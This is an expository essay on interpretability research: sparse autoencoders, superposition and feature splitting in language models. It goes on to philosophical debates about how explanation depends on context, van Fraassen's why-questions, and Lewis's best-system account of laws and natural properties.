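# Which features explain an AI model, and whether that depends on the purpose of the explanation

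## Features, sparse autoencoders and the question of what explains a model

Interpretability research tries to explain how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Training sets the numbers inside a network, and even the engineers who built it mostly cannot tell from those numbers how it works. Much of the research therefore works with *features*, which are properties of the input, such as being written in French or mentioning a dog, that a network represents internally and may use. Since 2023, a popular tool for finding features in language models has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that breaks the first one's internal states into simpler pieces. SAEs with different settings give different pieces for the same model.

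### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. To do this, it turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from the old one. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. A list of n numbers can be treated as a point in an n-dimensional space, called the activation space. A neuron is a single coordinate of a layer's activation space.

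Researchers look for meaning in the directions of this space. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of a model that has just processed the words "The keys on the table". One direction may work as a probe, meaning that the subject is plural if the activation reaches far enough along it. A direction may also work for steering, meaning that adding it to the activation makes "are" more probable relative to "is". A well-known older example uses word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for single words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result near the list for "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites this as one reason to think that networks represent features as directions.

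Some features have a neuron to themselves, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A researcher learns very little from knowing that this neuron is active.

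The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. An n-dimensional space has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, so many more features can fit if a little overlap does no harm. Levine illustrates the overlap with five features whose directions form a regular pentagon in a plane. When two neighbouring features are both active at strength 1, a reading along the first direction gives 1.31, and the extra 0.31 is interference from the second. This interference is tolerable as long as features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active at once.

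*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example that can be checked by hand. Two features, f₁ and f₂, are each present (1) or absent (0), independently, with a small probability p of being present. The network stores both in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, so h = 1 means the first feature is present and h = −1 means the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present and cancel out, which happens with probability p². As p shrinks, a decoder that can set negative values to zero recovers both features almost perfectly, while the best linear decoder never accounts for more than half the variance of either.

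A network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two feature directions are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features even though the directions do not overlap. They therefore define features as being in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover each feature to a stated accuracy. Applying this definition requires knowing the feature directions, which nobody knows at the outset for a trained network.

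### How a sparse autoencoder works

Finding the directions is a problem in dictionary learning. From a large collection of recorded activations, one has to infer a dictionary of directions and also, for each activation, the few dictionary entries that add up to it. An SAE attempts both together. In slightly simplified notation, the version that Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe has an encoder and a decoder:

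f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Here x is an activation of the model, a list of n numbers. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix E and adds a list of constants b. The function σ then makes every entry zero or positive, with most of them zero. The simplest choice of σ, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The result f has m entries, one for each item in the dictionary. These items are called *latents*, and a latent is active on an input when its entry in f is above zero. The decoder multiplies f by a second matrix D and adds constants c, which gives x̂, the SAE's approximate reconstruction of x. Each column of D is the direction of one latent. The researcher chooses the dictionary size m and usually makes it larger than n, since a dictionary with fewer latents than the network has features could not have a separate latent for each feature.

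Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following quantity small over millions or billions of activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. In the second, S(f) is a penalty that grows as f becomes less sparse. In ReLU versions, it is the sum of the entries of f. The number λ, which the researcher also chooses, sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Bricken and colleagues hold each decoder direction to length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking f and enlarging D to match. Some versions add a further term to revive latents that have stopped responding to anything.

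The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the number of latents active on an input, averaged over many inputs. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The dictionaries ranged from 768 to 98,304 latents, but L0 stayed between 35 and 44. Because L0 is a count, it provides no useful gradient for training, so the penalty uses S(f) instead. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries of f, so the researcher sets L0 directly by choosing k.

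The loss does not depend on what the model does next with x. Bricken and colleagues also chose a fairly weak algorithm because they worried that a stronger one might find features in the activations that the model itself couldn't access.

An SAE outputs numbers and directions without names. To label a latent, a researcher gathers passages on which it is active and looks for what they have in common. With thousands of latents, a language model has to do this work. Bricken and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude sample passages for a latent, asked it for an explanation, and then had it predict from that explanation alone how active the latent would be on text it had not seen. The predictions correlated with the true values considerably better for latents than for neurons. As Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position*, passing this test shows that a label separates the texts on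 which the latent is active from other texts, but not whether the latent has any causal role in the model.

### Two senses of "feature", and why a latent is neither yet

Interpretability researchers have used the word "feature" in two senses. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a 2024 post by the philosopher Iwan Williams, collects examples from the literature. In some passages, features are parts of the network, as when early layers "contain features like edge or curve detectors". In others, they are properties of the picture, "such as the color red", that a neuron responds to. Philosophers of mind call the first the *vehicle* of a representation, meaning whatever inside the system does the representing, and the second its *content*, meaning what is represented. On a map, for example, a blue line is the vehicle and the river it represents is the content.

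"The French feature" can therefore mean a direction in activation space or the property of being in French, and two models can represent the same property with different directions. Bricken and colleagues trained two small language models from different random starting points and found a latent for Arabic script in each. Over some 40 million tokens, the two latents' activations had a correlation of 0.91, so they represent the same property, or nearly the same, in different networks. Someone who asks which features explain a model may want to know which properties it represents, or which internal patterns represent them.

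There is also no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which seems wrong because it makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes any that a network discovers before people do. The third, which they adopted provisionally, counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

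A latent, meanwhile, is an item in the SAE's dictionary. An SAE with 4,096 places returns 4,096 directions whatever the model contains, and Shi and colleagues stress that the extra width supplies only candidates. They grade the claims one might make about a feature:

1. The activations carry some information about it.
2. A decoder of a stated kind can read its value accurately.
3. The method has found the network's own direction for it.
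4. The model behaves as before when the reconstruction takes the place of the original activation.
5. An intervention on the feature changes behaviour by the claimed route.
6. An account in terms of features predicts results that nobody used in fitting it.

Meeting one grade does not guarantee meeting the grades below it, so evidence for one claim may provide little support for another. Low reconstruction error and a readable label leave the causal claims untested. Bricken and colleagues tested those claims in particular cases. When they subtracted the Arabic latent's contribution from the activations, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text, and when they fixed the latent at its maximum, the model's output changed to match the label. These results are good evidence that this latent corresponds to something the model uses, but the tests cover only some of the thousands of latents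 in a dictionary.

### Feature splitting

The same 2023 work illustrates the problem with settings. Base64 is a way of writing arbitrary data as text, using letters, digits and two other symbols, and is found in web pages and email attachments. In a dictionary of 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, apparently active on every token of such strings. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents for the same layer of the same model, they found three, which together covered the same tokens as the original one. At 16,384 there were many more. Researchers call this *feature splitting*, where several narrower latents replace a broad one as the dictionary grows.

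Two of the three latents were easy to interpret. Within base64, one responds more to letters and the other to digits. They predict much the same continuations, except that the digit latent gives far less support to another digit. This is because the tokenizer would have merged two digits in a row into one token, so the token after a lone digit will start with something else. The third latent followed no obvious rule until the researchers noticed that it responds strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. It responds to base64 strings that encode ordinary text in ASCII, the standard character code for English.

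Feature splitting can expose distinctions that the model really draws and that nobody had thought to look for. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of "true features", many of them in tight clusters, and that a smaller dictionary summarises these. If so, the exact dictionary size matters less than it seems to, because coarse and fine dictionaries describe the same underlying set. But they said they were agnostic about whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". After experiments on dictionary size, Leask and colleagues advise researchers to pick the size that suits the task.

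### What the answer might depend on

Suppose a researcher has all three dictionaries, with one, three and many latents for base64 respectively. Which latents explain what the model does with a base64 string, and is there an answer before anyone has said what the explanation is for? Philosophers of science have asked much the same about laws of nature and about the properties that biology, psychology and economics use to state their findings.

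A common answer to the question of which features explain a model is that it depends on the purpose of the explanation. Joshi and colleagues trace a line of work that treats interpretability as relative to a purpose, and so judges an explanation by how well it serves a later use. But "it depends on the purpose" can mean at least four things, and some of them could be true even if others are false.

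Whether an explanation is good may depend on the fact it is supposed to explain, which philosophers call the explanandum. The single broad latent seems sufficient to explain why the model, midway through a base64 string, predicts more base64. But a latent that is active on both letters and digits is a poor explanation of why the model predicts that no digit will follow a lone digit, while the digit latent is a good one. Joshi and colleagues similarly separate three questions about refusal, the behaviour of a chat model that declines a request. They distinguish whether some activations predict refusal, whether changing them causes it, and whether a particular change would have stopped the model from answering a particular harmful prompt. Evidence that answers the first question does not answer the other two. People choose which question to ask, but the answer may still depend on the model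 rather than on their interests.

A stronger claim is that which features explain a model depends on how the explanation will be used. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) say in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that different decompositions (ways of dividing a network into parts) may work better for controlling outputs, understanding how a model generalises or detecting deception. That is hard to deny. But an engineer who wants to suppress base64 and an auditor who wants to find hidden messages in it are probably asking about different facts. If so, the use has only determined what is to be explained. The stronger claim requires two people who ask the same question about the same model and are right to accept different latents because of what each will do with the answer.

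Explanations also differ in their level of description, or how coarse or fine the properties they cite are. Williams and colleagues draw a comparison with the life sciences, where a neuron's firing can be a simple step in one explanation, while another explains the firing itself by the opening and closing of ion channels. They deny that the lower level is more real. The level can also vary when the fact being explained stays the same. For example, "it is base64" and "it is a letter in base64" might both explain why the model expects another base64 token on a given occasion. It is an open question whether these two explanations compete, or whether both are correct and one merely includes detail that the case does not need.

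Finally, an explanation may depend on the concepts its audience knows. Williams and colleagues distinguish explanations for theorists from those for people without specialist knowledge. The label "base64 that encodes ASCII", for example, is useless to somebody who knows neither term. Even specialists may lack words for some of what a model has learned. Elhage and colleagues imagine that AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has found an important chemical structure that no chemist yet understands, and Joshi and colleagues expect that some structure in models will require new words. An audience's vocabulary limits which explanations it can follow, but it doesn't affect what happens in the network when the latent is active. The model distinguished ASCII-encoding strings from other base64 before anyone worked out what "ICAgICAg" meant.

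## Explanation as the answer to a particular question

In Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim's classic 1948 account, a scientist explains a fact by deriving it from a general law and the particular circumstances, which makes explanation a relation between a theory and a fact. In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, a chapter of his book *The Scientific Image*, van Fraassen (1980) argued that the relation also includes the context in which somebody asks. He held that an explanation answers a why-question, and that the same words can express different why-questions in different contexts. If he is right, "which features explain this model?" is incomplete until somebody says what they want to know about the model.

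### The parts of a why-question

Van Fraassen identifies a why-question with three things:

1. The topic, P, is the fact that the questioner asks about.
2. The contrast class, X, is a set of alternatives that includes P. The question is why P is true rather than the others.
3. The relevance relation, R, fixes what sort of thing counts as a reason.

People who ask a why-question usually state only its topic and leave the contrast and the kind of reason they want to context. Someone who asks "Why is this conductor warped?" may want to know why this conductor warped rather than that one, or why it warped rather than kept its shape. One person may want the events that led up to the warping, while another already knows those and wants the standing conditions, such as a magnetic field. A third may want to know what function a warped conductor serves in the power station.

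When the contrast in a question changes, the kind of reason that answers it often changes too. If someone asks why Adam ate the apple rather than the pear, the answer is that Eve offered him an apple. That answer doesn't help someone who asks why he ate the apple rather than refusing it, and who probably wants to know his motives.

In van Fraassen's account, anyone who answers "P rather than the rest of X, because A" claims that P is true, that the other members of X are false and that A is true. The word "because" adds only that A bears the relation R to P and X. Van Fraassen deliberately leaves causes and laws of nature out of the meaning of "because", and critics later objected to this omission.

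### Why "are"?

The sentence opening "The keys on the table" shows how this works in a language model. Suppose that the model gives "are" a high probability as the next word. To get there, it computes a score s for each word w from its final activation x, roughly as s(w) = u(w)·x, where u(w) is a fixed list of numbers for that word. It then turns the scores into probabilities in such a way that, for any two words w and v,

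log [P(w) / P(v)] = s(w) − s(v) = (u(w) − u(v))·x

Now suppose that x is a sum of features, each with a direction d and a strength f. A feature's contribution to the contrast between w and v is then f × (u(w) − u(v))·d. This number depends on both words, so the same feature can matter a great deal for one contrast and not at all for another. Here are some invented figures for three features:

| Feature | "are" rather than "is" | "are" rather than "were" | "are" rather than "near" |
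|---|---|---|---|
| The subject is plural | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| The passage is in the present tense | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| A verb is due | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 6 |

With these totals, "are" is about 20 times as probable as "is", 7 times as probable as "were" and 400 times as probable as "near". The plural feature fully explains why "are" is more probable than "is", but not why it is more probable than "were". Whether the plural subject alone is a useful answer to "why 'are'?" therefore depends on which other word the person asking had in mind.

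The table also assumes a relevance relation, since it counts only direct contributions to the final scores. A researcher may instead want to know how information about "keys" reached the end of the phrase despite the singular noun "table" in between, which requires looking at features in earlier layers. Another may want to know what in the training data led the model to treat plural subjects this way, which a list of active features would not show.

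Van Fraassen also asks how well an answer favours the topic over its rivals. An answer can do this while making the topic less probable. In his example, ten hypotheses each start with a probability of 0.099, and the answer lowers one of them to 0.090 and the other nine almost to zero. Similarly, a feature might lower the probability of "are" by making some third word much more likely, and still explain why "are" scores higher than "is", because the comparison does not include the third word's score.

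Some questions about why one thing happened rather than another have no answer. *The Pragmatics of explanation* (Cani, 2016) describes how van Fraassen treats the case of paresis, a later stage of syphilis that only a small share of untreated people develop. If John has paresis and his brothers never had syphilis, his syphilis explains why he developed paresis and they didn't. But if the question is why he developed it when other people with untreated syphilis didn't, medicine has no answer, and the right response is to reject the question.

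Chatbots are a close parallel, because they usually pick each word by a random draw from the model's probabilities. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) therefore distinguishes the model, which returns the probabilities, from the larger system that draws the word. If "are" and "were" are equally probable and the system draws "were", the model's features can explain why it drew "were" rather than "near", but not why it drew "were" rather than "are".

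Some explanations may not need a contrast. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, considers a person who asks why a model made a decision about them. They may want to know which small changes to their data would have reversed it, which is a contrast between inputs. But they may also want to know why anyone used this model rather than another, and a question about small changes to the input doesn't cover that. Räz adds that if the model is simple enough, one can answer the person's open question in full by describing the whole function from inputs to outputs, and every contrast between inputs then follows. Nobody could take in such a description of a language model with tens of thousands of possible next words. People may therefore need contrasts because models are large, rather than because explanation itself requires them.

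### If any relevance relation will do

The best-known objection comes from Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*. The definition of a why-question places no limit on R, and they argue that almost anything can therefore explain almost anything. Two years later Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, gave the argument in a compact form:

1. Take any two true statements, A and B. Let B be "the model prefers 'are' to 'is'" and let A be "Mercury has no moons".
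2. Let the contrast class contain just B and its denial.
3. Let R be the relation that A bears to B and this contrast class, and that nothing else bears to anything.
4. The question "Why B?", with this X and this R, is a legitimate one as long as accepted knowledge implies B and does not rule out A.
5. Only A bears R to the topic, so "because A" is the only direct answer.

So far, Mercury's lack of moons (A) counts as an explanation of the model's grammar (B). Van Fraassen's next stage, which grades answers by how well they favour the topic, does not seem to rule this out. He grades answers against a selected part of background knowledge, and he leaves the selection to context. Anyone who knows that B is true also knows that "either A is false or B is true". That statement does not imply B by itself, so the rules seem to allow it into the selection. Together with A it does imply B, so the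 answer gets the highest grade.

*Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (Lloyd and Anderson, 1993) recounts a less artificial case. The question is why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day of that year, and the relevance relation is astral influence. An astrologer could answer with a true description of the planets' positions. Kitcher and Salmon say that one should reject the question, because astral influence is not a relevance relation according to present science, and they claim that van Fraassen has no means of rejecting it.

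They raise the same objection about the problem of asymmetry. One can derive the length of a tower's shadow from the tower's height, the position of the sun and the laws of optics. One can equally derive the height from the shadow, but that does not seem to explain the height. (Likewise, a researcher may infer from a strong preference for "are" that a plural feature is active, but the preference does not explain the activity.) Van Fraassen replies with a story in which the shadow does explain the height. A servant says that the owner of a country house killed the maid he loved, and built the tower just high enough that at every sunset its shadow would cover the terrace where he had first declared his love. Kitcher answers that the builder's plan explains the height here. The shadow's length is informative because it featured in the plan, and deriving the height from the shadow and optics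 alone still does not explain it.

Kitcher and Salmon conclude that van Fraassen's account faces a dilemma. Unless it limits what counts as relevant, anything can count as an explanation. But such limits would imply that theories have an objective explanatory virtue beyond fitting the observable facts, which he set out to deny.

### Replies

Lloyd and Anderson reply that *The Scientific Image* does limit relevance, a point they credit to the philosopher Alan Richardson. They quote a passage in which van Fraassen writes that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant", and that context determines which of the scientifically relevant factors are explanatorily relevant. Accepted science does not include astrology, so he can reject the Kennedy question as well. Cani uses the same passage against the artificial relation in the formal argument, since no accepted theory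 contains that relation.

Lloyd and Anderson illustrate the limit with a study of smoking and lung cancer. Someone asks why one member of a group developed cancer when the others did not, and wants an answer in terms of smoking history. Jane, who accepts the biomedical theory, answers that this person smoked two packs a day for twenty years. Dick firmly believes that smoking is irrelevant. To reject the question, he needs a scientific theory on which smoking does not matter, and neither his own conviction nor his tarot reader's agreement is enough.

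The reply is sound but limited, because it relies on accepted science, not the definition of a why-question, to restrict what counts as relevant. Interpretability has little accepted science, and researchers have no settled theory of which internal patterns are relevant to a model's output. They must therefore establish relevance case by case, for example by changing a feature and checking whether the model's preference for "are" over "is" changes. Kitcher keeps the three-part analysis of questions and says that the central task of a theory of explanation is to characterise the genuine relevance relations. He leaves open whether these are the same for all sciences and periods.

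The two sides still disagree about what "objectively relevant" means. Lloyd and Anderson hold that, in practice, an answer only has to be relevant according to accepted theories, because nobody has any other way to find out what is relevant. Cani accepts that astral influence would be an admissible relation in a community whose accepted science included astrology. That would make explanation relative to a community's theories, not to anyone's purpose. It also seems to confuse what people may reasonably accept with what is correct. If "astral influence" means that the planets affect when people die, then no answer bears that relation to Kennedy's death, whatever the community believes, because the planets have no such effect.

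### A weak thesis and a strong one

The weak thesis is that people's interests determine which question is asked, and the facts then determine which answers are correct. It is easily confused with the strong thesis, which is that interests also determine what counts as a correct answer. On the strong thesis, the same answer to the same fully stated question could be correct for an engineer and incorrect for an auditor.

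The relevance relation, R, makes the two theses harder to separate than they look. A defender of the weak thesis can make it true by definition by treating any disagreement between the engineer and the auditor as a difference in R, and so in the question. To prevent this, whether R holds must not depend on what the questioner wants. "Changes the odds of 'are' against 'is' when a researcher removes it" meets this requirement, but "satisfies me" does not. Räz similarly considers it harmless for context to fix how a request is interpreted, but rejects a radical context dependence that also dictates which answers are admissible. Once somebody has asked which nearby inputs would reverse a decision, the answer has to be based on where the model's boundary between decisions lies.

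Most of the familiar arguments for context dependence support only the weak thesis. In the table above, changing the contrast changes which column is relevant, but not the numbers in it. Cani repeats an example from the philosopher N. R. Hanson, in which a doctor explains a driver's death by haemorrhage, a patrolman by negligence and a mechanic by mechanical failure. All three can be right about the same crash, but whether the brakes were faulty doesn't depend on the mechanic's interest in them.

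Even the story of the tower supports the weak thesis. The owner says he gave the tower one foot of height for each year that Marie Antoinette would have lived by 1930, in memory of an ancestor who had greeted her on that spot. Whether his account or the servant's explains the height depends on what he intended when he built it, not on which story the visitor prefers.

Van Fraassen is closer to the weak thesis than his critics suggest. He says that people who ask for explanations always want descriptive information, and that a successful explanation is a successful description. His account of how to grade answers comes nearer to the strong thesis. One answer may be more likely to be true than another but favour the topic less, and he offers no formula for weighing these two criteria. Two people with the same question could therefore rank the same answers differently because of their interests,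 though those interests would not affect whether each answer is true.

### Theory-laden and value-laden explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation of a neural network is relative to the interpreter. It is theory-laden, because it depends on the interpreter's concepts and prior beliefs and on what they find easy to understand. It is also value-laden, because it depends on what they want to use it for. Someone who wants to make crude interventions may accept a coarser explanation than someone who needs a guarantee about the model's performance.

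The paper's example of theory-ladenness is the SAE. A researcher who trains one assumes that features are sparse and that the model represents them as directions, even though the researcher may think the results come from the data alone. The choice of design adds assumptions. TopK SAEs, which keep only the largest activations, rely on the assumption that a feature is rarely both weakly active and important.

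This shows that everyone who extracts features relies on a theory, but a theory can be wrong about a model. If a feature is often important when it is weak, a TopK SAE will tend to miss it, whether or not the researchers believe the assumption. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves warn that the wrong commitments can make the search for features intractable. That warning makes sense only if something other than the interpreter's theory determines which commitments are wrong, so this part of their case does not support the strong thesis.

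In support of value-ladenness, they cite a saying they call Dmitry's Koan, that one can interpret a neural network only at a given scale of precision, and add that one must also choose a metric for precision. Suppose one researcher wants to know why the model prefers "are" to "is", and another wants to know why the odds are 20 to 1 rather than 19 to 1. The plural feature may be enough for the first, while the second needs many small contributions that the table leaves out. The researchers have different purposes, but they also want different facts explained. Once the researchers have fixed the precision and the metric, the model determines whether an explanation meets the standard.

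Ayonrinde and Jaburi also point out that the application influences how much evidence researchers demand. An auditor of a safety-critical system may reasonably reject an explanation that someone tuning a chatbot's tone would accept. They differ over when to believe an explanation, and accepting a false one on weaker evidence does not make it true.

Their argument goes beyond the weak thesis in one respect, its use of the word "best". They want explanations to be understandable as well as accurate. Of two accurate answers to the same question, a chemist may find one easier to understand and a linguist the other, so which is best can vary while the question stays fixed. The ranking of correct answers therefore depends on purpose. It would be odd for them to make correctness itself relative, because they also hold that each model has a single underlying explanation against which to measure all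 others.

### Which behaviour, over which examples

A why-question about a model usually concerns a pattern over many inputs, so whoever asks it must also specify which inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation as faithful to a model over a given distribution of data to the extent that the intermediate steps it describes closely match the model's activations on that data. Matching only the model's final output is not enough. On this view, a mechanistic explanation always explains some behaviour over some distribution of examples.

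Theories of how networks learn need similar limits. Zhao's (2026) monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the example of theorems about "lazy" training, in which a network's features hardly change. Such a theorem may explain why training converges in very wide networks without explaining how networks learn features.

The choice of distribution can determine which explanations a test can tell apart. Suppose every test sentence is as short as "The keys are here". Then the explanation that the model tracks whether the *subject* is plural predicts the same verbs as the explanation that it tracks whether the *latest noun* is plural. Their predictions differ after "The keys on the table", because the subject is plural and the latest noun is singular. Someone who cares only about short sentences can use whichever explanation is more convenient, since both predict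 the verb equally well. But their choice is no evidence about which property the model represents, and a single longer sentence may show that they chose the wrong one.

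## Why simplicity depends on the choice of vocabulary

Kitcher and Salmon asked for an objective limit on what can explain what, and laws of nature are an obvious candidate. If no law connects the positions of the planets with the deaths of presidents, then the planets do not explain Kennedy's death, even if an astrologer believes they do. But some true generalisations are accidents rather than laws. Chen (2023), in *Laws of Physics*, gives the example of a pocket in which every coin is silver, which is no reason to think that another coin would have been silver if it had been in the pocket. A popular account treats laws as the generalisations that belong in a simple summary of the world, but how simple a summary is depends on the vocabulary used to write it.

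### Lewis's best system account

The philosopher David Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, took the idea from John Stuart Mill and Frank Ramsey. Consider everything that ever happens, anywhere in space and time, and all the ways of summarising it. A candidate summary, or system, is a set of true sentences together with everything that follows from them. Some of the sentences serve as axioms, from which the rest follow. Three notions decide which system is best:

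- *Simplicity* is a matter of how short and uncomplicated the axioms are.
- *Strength* is a matter of how much the system rules out. As Sider (2025), in *Accept No Substitutes*, explains, a system is stronger if it is true in fewer possible worlds, where a possible world is a complete way that things might have been.
- *Balance* is the trade-off between them. The best system is as strong as it can be without losing too much simplicity.

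Simplicity and strength are each easy to achieve alone. "Everything is identical with itself" is simple but rules out nothing, while a list of the state of every field at every point rules out almost everything but is far too long. The laws are the regularities in the best system or, if several systems tie, in all of them. On this view laws summarize what matter does rather than make it happen. The regularity about the silver coins is presumably not a law, because a sentence about one pocket lengthens the system and rules out very little.

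Nobody has a formula for balancing simplicity against strength. Physicists' standards could supply one, but Sider points out that if laws were by definition whatever today's physics departments rank highest, there would have been no laws without physics departments. Lewis hoped that the same laws would come out best on every reasonable standard. If they don't, the laws depend partly on human judgements about simplicity, a problem that Lewis called "ratbag idealism" and that Chen discusses.

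### "Everything is F"

Suppose that nature is kind and the standards agree. Lewis saw that the account still fails if systems may use any words at all:

1. Let F be a predicate that is true of exactly the things in our world, and of nothing in any world that differs from ours.
2. Treat F as a basic word, with no definition that would add to the length of a system.
3. The system with the single axiom "everything is F" is then about as simple as a system can be.
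4. It is also as strong as a system can be, because it is true only in worlds exactly like ours.

"Everything is F" is both simpler and stronger than the equations of physics, so simplicity and strength no longer have to be traded off. It implies every truth, so every true generalisation becomes a law, including the one about the coins. The same method works for weaker systems, because one can always define a predicate that applies to exactly the things in the worlds where a given system is true. The same content can therefore take a long or short sentence to state, depending on which words are basic, much as a sparse description of an activation depends on the SAE's dictionary.

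A natural reply is that "everything is F" is useless because nobody could calculate anything from it. It implies that ice floats only in the sense that ice floats in every possible world where everything is F. Lewis considered counting only the consequences that one can deduce in a specified logical system, but thought this would not solve the problem by itself. Wilhelm's *Tractability and Laws* adds ease of calculation to simplicity and strength as a virtue of systems.

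An example from Gómez Sánchez, in *Naturalness by Law*, suggests that ease of calculation would not be enough to identify the right properties. Suppose the only law of our world is that force equals mass times acceleration. Let an object's "schmass" be the square root of its mass in some other worlds that obey this law, such as those with just two particles, and equal to its mass everywhere else. Mass and schmass never differ in our world, so "force equals schmass times acceleration" is also true, and it is just as short and easy to calculate with. It is even slightly stronger, because it is false in the two-particle worlds that the ordinary law allows. But physicists who wrote the law with schmass would have picked the wrong property.

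### Natural properties

Lewis's remedy is to require that the basic words in the axioms refer only to perfectly natural properties. He counts any class of actual or possible things as a property. Any two things therefore share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, whether they are exact duplicates or nothing alike. Only a small minority of properties are natural. Sharing them makes things resemble each other, and they matter to what things can cause. Mass and charge are the usual examples of perfectly natural properties. Being metallic is natural to a lesser degree, and Chen's example of a less natural property is having negative charge or being the Eiffel Tower.

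Lewis thought this distinction was already part of science. When physicists discovered that neutrinos are not all alike, they discovered that a *natural* property distinguishes some neutrinos from others. They did not need an experiment to know that different neutrinos belong to different classes, since any two things do. Physicists also posit new natural properties, such as the "colours" of quarks, because they cannot find satisfactory laws without them. Sider defends the distinction in similar terms, while other philosophers drop it and accept laws that are relative to a vocabulary.

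Explanation seems to need the distinction too. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before the year 3000, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Gómez Sánchez points out that a traffic light that turns green today also turns grue. The waiting cars would not have moved if the light had not turned green, but they also would not have moved if it had not turned grue, because in the nearest possibility where it doesn't turn grue, it doesn't turn green either. So asking what would have happened otherwise does not show that the cars moved because the light was green rather than because it was grue. Experiments on language models have the same limitation. When a researcher removes a feature and the output changes, the result fits any property, however contrived, that coincides with the feature on the inputs and interventions tested.

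### What makes a special-science property natural

Lewis's restriction suits fundamental physics, but it excludes "spinach", "city", "hunger" and "base64" from the basic vocabulary. The special sciences nevertheless rely on generalisations about such things. Gómez Sánchez offers "spinach is iron-rich" as a modest example. People can use it to predict what will happen, and to work out what would have happened if they had eaten more spinach. She calls such reliable regularities laws even if they have exceptions, and therefore lets a system trade some accuracy for simplicity and strength. Some physicists hope for a few short fundamental laws, but there might be a vast number of laws in her sense.

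Chen describes a looser rule, which he credits to Michael Hicks and Jonathan Schaffer. Systems may refer to less natural properties, but the degree of naturalness counts in the ranking alongside simplicity and strength. A system can then use the term "hunger", but ranking it requires a measure of how natural hunger is. Schwarz, in *On Gomez Sanchez on naturalness and laws*, gives three possible sources for the naturalness of a special-science property.

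On one view, the human mind makes some vocabularies more natural than others. Red and green are natural because people with human eyes find regularities about them easy to work with, and fish or aliens with other senses might reasonably consider the same regularities contrived. An audience's concepts would then affect which generalisations are laws, and not just which ones the audience can follow. Schwarz accepts that usefulness to humans could play some role, but he denies that the patterns of the special sciences are objectively on a par with any gerrymandered list. Gómez Sánchez has a similar worry about Nelson Goodman, who invented "grue" and held that people should extrapolate with whichever predicates they have used successfully so far. If that is the only standard, we cannot criticise beings who expect emeralds first seen after 3000 to be blue, and meeting them gives us no reason to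 revise our own expectations.

Gómez Sánchez argues against treating the naturalness of green or of pain as a basic fact, with no explanation. Water molecules resemble each other because they are all water molecules, and also because each consists of two hydrogen atoms bonded to an oxygen atom. These look like one explanation at two levels. But if it is a basic fact that *water molecule* is natural, they are two unrelated explanations of the same resemblance, and the molecules would have been just as alike if hydrogen and oxygen had been arbitrary groupings. She also finds it plausible that fundamental truths involve only fundamental properties. If so, "green is natural" can't be a fundamental truth, because green isn't a fundamental property.

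The remaining possibility is that the naturalness of special-science properties depends in some way on fundamental properties. Schwarz and Gómez Sánchez both prefer this view, but it is difficult to explain how the dependence works.

### Why a short definition is not enough

In a 1986 book, Lewis suggested that the shorter a property's simplest definition in fundamental terms, the more natural the property is. This measure correctly counts F as unnatural, because defining F in terms of mass, charge and position would require describing the whole world. It also rightly counts acceleration as fairly natural. If position and time are fundamental, acceleration is not, but Sider notes that replacing it in Newton's law with the second derivative of position with respect to time makes the law hardly any longer.

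Pain is a harder case. Humans, octopuses and perhaps some aliens can all be in pain, although their bodies work very differently. A physical definition of pain might be a list, "state A or state B or state C…", with an entry for each way of being in pain. The list could be infinite. Gómez Sánchez points out that even if it is finite, deleting a few entries gives a shorter definition but a *less* natural property than pain. It would be odd to have laws about creatures that are in pain but not in the octopus way.

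Defining pain by its role, as a state that certain stimuli cause and that leads to certain behaviour, has the same problem. Deleting one stimulus and one kind of behaviour makes the definition shorter but the property less natural. Schwarz calls measuring naturalness by length of definition "a terrible idea". He says it would make red much less natural than a property he makes up from negative charge, a mass of one kilogram and the absence of positive charges within ten metres.

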